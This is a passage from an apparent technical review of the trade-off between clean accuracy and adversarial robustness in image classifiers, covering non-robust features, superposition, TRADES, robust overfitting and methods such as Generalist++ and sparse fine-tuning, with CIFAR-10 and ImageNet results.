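1. They took a training image x from class y, such as a dog, and chose another class t, such as "cat".
2. They altered x slightly until a standard network classified it as t. To a person it still looked like a dog.
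3. They labelled the altered image t and added it to a new training set.
4. They trained a new network on this set in the usual way and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. When the researchers chose each image's new label t at random, a network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the originals and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful.

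A follow-up by another researcher found that a small part of the accuracy comes from faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the target class, which the perturbations had also added. Such traces are less able to explain the result of a second version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong label, for example labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned the visible features from these images would call test dogs cats and score close to zero, but the network scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random wrong labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

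They also ran the separation in the other direction. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. The new image kept the features that the robust network uses, but everything else in it had no connection to the label. A network trained on these images in the usual way was accurate and fairly robust on the original test set. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

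These experiments are strong evidence that standard models use brittle patterns that help them classify clean images. Adversarial training can therefore lower clean accuracy by teaching a model to ignore those patterns. But the loss is unavoidable only if the brittle patterns contain information that the robust ones lack. A network that reaches 43.7% accuracy using brittle patterns alone shows that they carry information, but robust patterns such as ears and tails may carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which standard training learns a brittle classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

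They also concede that other kinds of adversarial example may exist. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and a new network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to clean images.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features, rather than to the features themselves. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

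On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the interference is too small to matter. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The small effects add up as they do in the linear classifier with 1,000 small weights, but here they come from overlap between features inside the network.

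Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them the network stores in superposition. Across 30 networks trained on features of differing rarity, vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from one dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the interference between features.

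The evidence from a realistic network is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in an image classifier or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders for four versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of robustness. Sparse autoencoders are trained to rebuild a network's internal signals from a small number of active features. The more robust the network, the better the reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation.

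The ResNet-18 result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and its signals should be easier for an autoencoder to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis can also account for the results from the mislabelled training sets, by arguing that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that the network actually uses.

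The accounts imply different answers to whether a larger network could be both robust and accurate. Gorton and Lewis suggest that clean accuracy falls because a network with less superposition can store fewer features. If so, a larger network should be able to store the same features with less overlap and regain the accuracy. But if the lost accuracy depended on brittle information in the images that nothing else can replace, a larger network will not regain it.

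### Are the classes far enough apart?

Some critics of the claim that the trade-off is inevitable try to show directly that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and a classifier assigns every input to the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε, the altered image is still within ε of the original and more than ε from every image of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier is therefore perfect on both clean and attacked images.

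Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in several common datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 of 255 steps. At a budget of 8/255, the argument requires more than 16 steps. They concluded that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images, and that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods.

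This conclusion goes further than the measurement allows, because the argument requires all possible images from different classes to be far apart, and Yang and colleagues could only measure a sample. A sample can mislead, as the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from it, with the 10,000 weak features described above. Each weak feature varies so much at random that every pair of inputs from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the argument requires a difference of only 0.12. This sample passes the distance test easily, although the theorem rules out any classifier that is both very accurate and robust.

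Human vision suggests that a robust model need not be less accurate. Researchers choose perturbations that people do not notice, so people classify clean and attacked images equally accurately. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to reject explanations that assume no classifier can do so. Tsipras and colleagues had already responded to this argument by noting that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

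Both sides can be right. If people don't notice the perturbations, a robust classifier at least as accurate as people is possible. But some altered images do mislead people, and the best standard model may be more accurate than people are. If that model gets its last few points of accuracy from patterns people can't see, a robust model may be unable to match it.

### How correct training data can make a model worse

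Raghunathan and colleagues proved that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every training label is correct. They studied linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results.

Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 5, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 5. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, (0, 0, 5). If we add a second input, (1, 1, 0), with the correct output 1, the method gives (½, ½, 5) instead. The second example has moved the first weight closer to its true value and the second weight further from its own.

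Whether the new example helps depends on the inputs the model later receives. If the first input value has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. With these weights, the new example increases the error if the second variance is more than three times the first. In adversarial training, the altered images correspond to the added example. They give the model correct information in some directions, but the preference for small weights turns that information into errors in other directions.

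A third example, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all the weights exactly and remove the error, so the loss in this setting disappears with enough data. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images, and they suggest it would vanish with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit disappeared and robust models fell behind standard ones. Neither experiment shows what happens with unlimited data, because neither used more data than an ordinary dataset contains. The gap could also widen at first, while the standard model is still learning brittle features, and narrow later. Raghunathan and colleagues' proof is therefore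 better evidence than their graph, but it covers only linear regression.

Raghunathan and colleagues also propose a remedy called robust self-training. A standard model first labels a large collection of unlabelled images. The robust model then trains on altered inputs while also learning to match the standard model's labels on those images. For linear regression without noise, they proved that this makes the model as robust as possible with no increase in clean error. For networks on CIFAR-10, it lowered both clean and robust error compared with ordinary adversarial training, at every size of labelled training set they tried. This shows that the method reduces the loss of accuracy, but not whether it eliminates the loss.

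Robustness is also harder to learn than accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of normally distributed inputs with d features. They proved that one labelled example can be enough for an accurate classifier, while a robust one can need a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. A classifier learned from one example has weights that are mostly noise. On clean inputs the noise largely cancels, but an attacker of a linear classifier gains from the absolute size of every weight, so none of the noise cancels.

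### Simple classifiers and strict definitions

Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), argued that robust models lose accuracy because they are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, quote his result for linear classifiers on one artificial problem:

(robust error) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0.

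As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%. Nakkiran argued that a more complex classifier can avoid this. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved, δp/(1 − p), applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as another limit on linear classifiers. Only a companion theorem is about linear models. It shows that standard training picks the weak features and adversarial training picks the reliable one.

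Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that deep networks lose accuracy because they are too simple, since such networks can memorise even randomly labelled images. But a network that can fit its training images, including attacked ones, might still be too simple to learn a rule that is also robust on new images, so Nakkiran's explanation may apply in part.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) criticize the usual goal of robust training, which is for a model to give the same class probabilities for an image and for every allowed alteration of it. The true probabilities may change when the image is altered. If an ambiguous picture is 60% likely to be a cat and a slightly altered version is 55% likely, a model trained to give 60% for both will be wrong about the altered one. The researchers propose comparing the model's answer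 for an altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image. The same model is then ideal for both clean and robust training, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

The new definition corrects a real flaw, but it can also exclude errors that users care about. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input most probably belongs to the other class, judged by its features alone. A standard classifier that chooses the other class is therefore correct under the new definition, even though the attacker has just reversed its answer. A bank that wants to know who is really in front of the camera would still count that answer as a mistake.

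### Linear transformers and unequal features

Two papers from October 2026 study the trade-off when data is unlimited. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. The model reads some labelled examples of a new task and then classifies another input, without changing its parameters.

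Kumano assumes that the inputs in each class are normally distributed and that all tasks share the same means and variances, apart from a rotation. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget too small to cancel the difference between the classes, and the model has enough layers for the complexity of the data. Under these conditions, an adversarially trained model approaches the highest possible robust accuracy as the number of training tasks and examples grows. Even with unlimited tasks and examples, it has lower clean accuracy than the best standard classifier, unless all the directions that separate the classes have the same variance.

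The reason is that the two classifiers weight the features differently. If the features are independent, and feature i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives it a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust one uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's budget. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar shift in 2019 for a classifier of normally distributed data.

Take one strong but noisy feature, with mean 1.5 and variance 1, and one weak but steady feature, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The formula gives these results for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25:

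| Classifier | Weight on strong feature | Weight on weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1.5 | 20 | 99.4% | 69% |
| Most robust | 1.33 | 1.47 | 95.6% | 91% |

Because the weak feature hardly varies, it is very informative on clean data and very easy to attack. The most robust classifier gives it almost no weight and loses 3.7 points of clean accuracy. If both features had the same variance, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor, and the classifier's decisions would not change.

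Equal variances are a special case, so problems in this family generally involve some loss of accuracy, though the theorem does not quantify it. Kumano also trained ordinary-attention transformers to distinguish between pairs of photograph classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

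Kumano also proved a counterpart to the result of Schmidt and colleagues. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, a model needs one example for clean inputs but a number proportional to √d for attacked ones, once d is large enough. The theorem assumes an unusually strong attacker, who can cancel all but a small, fixed part of the difference between the classes.

### How far does the decision boundary move?

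Morris and colleagues put an upper bound on how much accuracy a robust classifier can lose. They treat a two-class classifier as a region of space, of any shape, with one class inside it and the other outside. The greatest distance between the most accurate region and the most robust one is at most a constant times √ε if the boundary of the most accurate region may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth.

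The theorem requires the density of each class to vary continuously and one class to become clearly more common with distance from the boundary. It applies only within a bounded part of the space.

The loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to the square of the distance the boundary moves. The two classes are equally common at the original boundary, so assigning a point just beside it to the less likely class lowers expected accuracy only slightly. As the boundary moves farther, more points are assigned to the less likely class, and each lowers accuracy by more on average. For a smooth boundary, halving a small budget should therefore cut the loss to about a quarter. In the two-feature example, halving the budget from 0.25 to 0.125 cuts the loss in clean accuracy even more sharply, from 3.7 points to 0.6.

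The theorem of Morris and colleagues is compatible with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, whose attacker causes very large losses with a tiny budget, because the constant in the theorem depends on the data. For any fixed problem, the loss disappears as the budget approaches zero. Tsipras and colleagues instead keep the budget at 2η or more, and η can keep shrinking as the number of weak features grows. An attack that is tiny by the standards of human vision can still be large compared with the features a classifier uses.

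Morris and colleagues extend the guarantee to finite data, but it requires at least about (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where ε is the perturbation budget, d is the number of values per input, and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and a budget of 8/255, even the lowest C gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so many fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

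Both 2026 papers are too new to have received much outside scrutiny. In both cases, the researchers used AI tools for parts of the proofs and take responsibility for the result.

### How much of the loss on photographs is unavoidable?

The theorems are easier to reconcile once we separate the classifiers they cover from the data they assume.

| Result | Classifiers covered | With unlimited data |
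|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues: limit on robust accuracy | All | The limit remains |
| Kumano: loss of clean accuracy | Linear transformers that reach the best possible robust accuracy | The loss remains if the variances differ |
| Morris and colleagues: limit on boundary movement | The most robust classifier of any shape | Some movement may remain, within the limit |
| Nakkiran: conflict between clean and robust error | Linear | The conflict remains, but a more complex classifier can avoid it |
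| Raghunathan and colleagues: harm from correct examples | Linear regression that prefers small weights | The harm disappears |
| Schmidt and colleagues: additional examples needed | All, for normally distributed data | The difficulty disappears |

The history of CIFAR-10 roughly indicates which of these matter for photographs. In 2018, the network that Tsipras and colleagues trained at 8/255 had 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy. The leader of the April 2026 table has 93.68% and 73.71% at the same budget, under a stronger attack, and is more accurate on clean images than their standard network was. The test images have not changed, so they cannot have caused the earlier model's lower scores. At least 14 points of its clean error came from its size, training method or supply of data.

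The remaining gap of about six points to the best standard model is harder to interpret. Some of it may also be avoidable. But the leader still fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and a model that withstood nearly all attacks might have to give up more brittle features than today's models do. To calculate the limit, we would need to know how accurate a classifier could be using only robust features, the equivalent of p in the artificial problem, and nobody has measured that for photographs.

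## How does adversarial training work, and where does it lose accuracy?

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it in 2017, looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

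The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change δᵢ to image xᵢ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem. Nobody can solve either exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between them. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, typically 128, with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD against the current model, usually for ten steps, to alter each image.
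3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Calculate how each parameter affects this loss and move all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack at every training step, because adversarial examples made for an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. This slows training. A standard training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step takes the same, so a training step with ten attack steps takes eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than ten times.

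### TRADES and the two kinds of error

In the objective above, an image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts in the same way as one that it gets wrong only under attack. Zhang and colleagues separated the two. If the attacker can make a model misclassify an image, either the model already misclassifies the original (natural error) or it classifies the original correctly but some allowed change reverses the answer (boundary error). No image can belong to both groups, so

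robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A developer could then minimise a weighted sum of the two errors. But these errors are counts, and a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves a count unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. The developer therefore replaces each count with a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the count.

With two classes, suppose the model gives an image x a score f(x) and picks the class by its sign. A boundary error requires an allowed image x′ whose score is zero or has the opposite sign, so that f(x) · f(x′) ≤ 0. The function φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is decreasing, always positive, and equal to 1 at a = 0, so φ of this product is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative. If we take the largest φ(f(x) · f(x′)) over all allowed x′ for each image, the average of these values is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Lowering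 that average lowers the upper bound on the boundary error. In the same way, the average of φ(f(x) · y), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1), is an upper bound on the natural error. Zhang and colleagues proved a more refined version of the bound on boundary error and showed that no tighter one holds for every possible distribution of data.

For many classes, the resulting loss for one image is

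cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) now stands for the model's class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. This method is TRADES. The first term uses the clean image and its label. The second compares the model's answers before and after the attack and ignores the label, so a cat that the model calls a dog in both cases adds nothing to it. The attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image, because at the image itself the two answers are identical and the gradient is zero.

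The weight β sets how much a changed answer matters compared with a wrong one. In an artificial example, the inputs are points on a line and the class alternates every ε, so every point is within reach of the other class. The most accurate classifier is right about every clean input and wrong about every attacked one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time on both clean and attacked inputs. TRADES tends towards the first classifier when β is close to zero and towards the second when β is very large.

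The same effect is milder on photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD. The last column shows the results of the earlier break-even calculation for four of these models.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Better than the row above when attackers alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
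| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | more than 19% of inputs |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | more than 39% of inputs |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | more than 68% of inputs |

Each further increase in β adds less robustness for each point of accuracy lost. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

### Three early results on one architecture

Three RobustBench entries for WideResNet-34-10 show the effect of separating the errors. All three models were trained on CIFAR-10 without additional data and tested with AutoAttack.

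| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.86% | 43.10% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | 85.36% | 56.17% | 14.64% | 29.19% |

TRADES increased natural error by 2.2 points and reduced boundary error by 11.3 points. Its figures are slightly too favorable because Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 1% smaller than 8/255. Their own test, with 20 steps of PGD, gave a robust accuracy of 56.61%, 3.5 points above the AutoAttack result.

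Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the model's parameters as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update at the shifted values, and then removes the shift. This favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change a little, and models with such parameters tend to do better on new images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists the method on the same architecture at 85.63% clean accuracy and only 53.32% robust accuracy. Developers can add weight perturbation to either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, and this choice may account for the difference.

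The current leading model on CIFAR-10 performs far better than all three, though it is also larger and was trained on much more data.

### Robust overfitting

Training a standard model for a long time does little harm to its test accuracy. But in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

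Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced the fall in robust test accuracy to a minority of the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often models misclassified them during training. At epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the training set), they reduced the size of the updates. Robust accuracy then began to climb on the 10,000 hardest training images and to drop quickly on the test images. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images didn't change. The drop on the test images was steeper for larger perturbation budgets, and a standard model lost only a little test accuracy at the same point.

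The usual remedy is early stopping. The developer attacks the model on held-out images after each epoch and keeps the version with the highest robust accuracy. This adds little computation to training, but the quality of the choice depends on the attack. Developers often use a short run of PGD because AutoAttack is too slow to repeat every epoch.

### When the training attack stops working

The simplest way to speed up adversarial training is to replace the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step, which cuts each update from eleven pairs of forward and backward passes to two. This can work well for many epochs, but then accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero within about an epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. It happens because the loss around each image has become so curved that one long step lands on an image that doesn't fool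 the model and misses closer ones that would. From then on, the model trains on attacks that no longer work.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) describes two groups of fixes for the collapse in single-step training. One group adds penalties that keep the gradient from changing too quickly around an image, and the other changes how the single step is chosen. Even when single-step training doesn't collapse, it can produce a weaker model. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The single-step version had 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy, and the multi-step version had 64.02% and 34.96%. The two training recipes may differ in other ways, so the shorter attack may not explain the whole gap.

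TRADES can fail in a related way even with a multi-step attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. Two of their runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under Square Attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
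| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable model scores better than the regular model on both clean images and PGD, so a developer who tested only with PGD would choose it and might believe it had reduced the trade-off. Under AutoAttack, it is only about half as robust as the regular model. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is far more effective against it than PGD is, and this is a typical sign of hidden gradients. Early stopping makes the problem worse if the version to keep is chosen by its PGD score, because versions with hidden gradients score highest.

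Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the second term of the TRADES loss, which falls when the model's outputs on clean and attacked images become more alike. This can happen because the model becomes more robust, or because it becomes so irregular around each image that the attack fails to find a change that fools it. In some epochs of one unstable run, the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

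The failure depends strongly on the settings. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable for batches of 128, seven for batches of 256 and none for batches of 512. With β = 6, at most one run in ten was unstable. CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, was less prone to the problem. The 53.08% result for WideResNet-34-10 is fairly safe from it, since that model used β = 6 and AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but the PGD results for low values of β are more suspect.

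Some unstable models recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues propose triggering this recovery by monitoring how well the training attack converges and adding random noise to the images when it stops converging.

### Should training concentrate on the images near the boundary?

Many attempts to recover lost accuracy change how the model learns from images close to its decision boundary. Two 2021 methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. On WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, Wang and Liu list GAIRAT at 83.00% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, and MAIL at 82.20% and 43.30%. Both methods score lower on both measures than the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues.

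Wang and Liu offer a reason, based on how much a ResNet-18's scores changed when they attacked each CIFAR-10 image. In a standard model, the scores changed more on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In an adversarially trained model, the opposite was true. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained model has already learned to ignore the perturbation on images where the attack still succeeds, perhaps too well, and that the attack succeeds because the decision boundary is too close. Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Attacks rarely succeed on confident predictions, which have larger scores with more room to change.

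Robust perception adversarial training (RPAT) adds a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty encourages the model's scores for the image halfway between the clean and attacked images to be halfway between its scores for those two images. The scores may still change under attack, but they should change steadily. If the attack lowers the score of the correct class from 4 to 2, the score at the midpoint should be 3. A midpoint score of 3.9 would bring a large penalty, because it would mean that the score barely moves at first and then drops abruptly.

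Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the CIFAR-10 training images that the model classified correctly but misclassified after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitably weakened attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images sharply lowered robustness. Full-strength attacks on the most vulnerable images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without making the model more robust.

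Robust Alignment therefore uses a smaller budget for these images. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image (cropped or flipped, for instance), attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. It then trains the model to make its prediction for the blend match its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

The two papers have the same lead author and report identical ResNet-18 baselines, so their results are easy to compare. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

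| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| The same with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| The same with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% |

Consistency training, an earlier method, trains the model to give similar predictions for attacked versions of two altered copies of an image. Adding RPAT to it gives better results than Robust Alignment on both measures. RPAT's improvements over the baselines are about a point or less, and they aren't consistent. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.15. Adding it to another method, MART, lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

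Wang, Ye and colleagues claim a clearer lead over RPAT on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Their best version reaches 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy, and they list RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75%. But Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT on that network in their own paper, which reduces the lead to 0.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 points of robust accuracy.

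On WideResNet-34-10, the strongest RPAT version without additional image mixing has 86.76% clean accuracy and 54.97% robust accuracy. The 2020 RobustBench entry for weight perturbation has 85.36% and 56.17%, so the method from five years later is 1.4 points better on clean images and 1.2 points worse under attack. For a fixed network and dataset, changes to the training loss now seem to trade one kind of accuracy for the other more than they improve one without lowering the other.

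### Images that help accuracy and harm robustness

Lee and colleagues tested whether removing the hardest training images improves a model. They removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained adversarially on the rest.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
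| Without the hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training without the hard images made the model more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. These images therefore account for a measurable part of the trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hard images contain few robust features, so a model can fit attacked versions of them only by memorising them.

A further experiment, with models trained on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest images, supports this. Standard training reached 77.60% clean accuracy with the hardest images and 78.46% with the easiest. Adversarial training reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy with the easiest images, but only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy with the hardest, and that robust accuracy is worse than guessing. The hard images clearly contain information about the classes, but models learned little of it through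 adversarial training.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence of memorisation. Models trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, while models trained without them scored 0%. But the researchers chose these images because models tend to get them wrong, so a very low score was likely without training on them.

Removing hard images is a crude remedy. Removing up to about a fifth of the training set helped, but removing more did harm, and the best share depended on the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues prefer to soften the labels. In standard training, the target probability for the correct class is 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target a little and divides the rest among the other classes. Their method lowers it further for harder images, which reduces the pressure on the model to memorise them. In a preliminary test that smoothed the labels of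 all the selected hard images equally, robust accuracy rose about as much as with removal, and clean accuracy fell less.

This fits the finding of Wang, Ye and colleagues, although the two groups define difficult images differently. Difficult images seem worth keeping for clean accuracy, but the model should not have to answer full-strength attacks on them confidently.

### Combining a standard model with a robust one

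*Generalist++* divides the work between two copies of a network. One copy trains on clean images and the other on attacked images, each with its own learning rate and other settings. A third set of parameters, the global model, follows a running average of the two:

θ_global ← 0.999 · θ_global + 0.001 · (γ · θ_robust + (1 − γ) · θ_clean).

Here γ sets the robust copy's share of the average. The two copies train separately for the first 75 epochs. After that, the global parameters periodically replace those of both copies, which keeps the copies close enough for their average to work as a network. Only the global model remains at the end, and it's no larger or slower than an ordinary one. Training takes only slightly more computation, because the clean copy adds one pair of passes to the eleven that the robust copy needs.

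Wang, Mo and colleagues' method raises clean accuracy much more than RPAT or Robust Alignment does. In their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training reached 84.32% clean accuracy and 44.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while their method reached 89.09% and 46.07%. With WideResNet-32-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.32% to 91.03% and robust accuracy from 46.11% to 52.91%. Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging parameters over time, which also helps ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gains were smaller, at 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy.

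Their ResNet-18 baseline differs from the one in the RPAT and Robust Alignment papers by 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy, although the architecture, data and attack are the same. Differences in training recipe can therefore change accuracy by more than the improvements that RPAT and Robust Alignment report. If the published results are compared directly anyway, the *Generalist++* network is 5.9 points more accurate on clean images than ordinary adversarial training with RPAT and 1.9 points less accurate under attack. It would then be more accurate overall unless attackers altered more than about 75% of inputs.

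A variant replaces the clean copy with one trained against ℓ2 attacks. With ResNet-18, the variant was 65.09% accurate under ℓ2 attacks of size about 0.5, compared with 56.99% for ordinary adversarial training, which used only ℓ∞ attacks. Its clean accuracy was 86.94%, about two points below the version with a clean copy.

Averaging produces one fixed compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Hou and Liu's adjustable network instead lets the operator change the compromise without retraining.

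### Changing only a few parameters

Developers increasingly start with a large model that someone else has trained and then make it robust. Full adversarial training changes every parameter, needs a lot of memory, and may damage what the model had learned. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to save memory, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. It usually leaves the model less robust than full training does.

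Wang, Ding and Wang looked for a better choice of parameters to train. In a vision transformer, ViT-B, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their method measures the gradients for one epoch, then trains only the parameters with the largest gradients. On ViT-B, it was 3.0 points more accurate than LoRA on clean images and 2.8 points more accurate under PGD, and it trained 3.1 million parameters instead of LoRA's 4.7 million. It also beat full adversarial training under all four attacks they tried on ViT-B, and came close to it on two other transformers.

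They call the selected parameters robustness-critical. When they set these 5% to zero in a trained model, robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, compared with 39.48% after they zeroed a random 5%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the parameters evidently matter for classification in general. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the drop in clean accuracy alone would have lowered it to 29.82% or less.

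The method saves memory but needs about as much computation as full adversarial training. Each training step still runs the full attack and computes the gradient for every parameter before discarding most of those gradients.

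## Can more data and larger models raise both accuracy and robustness?

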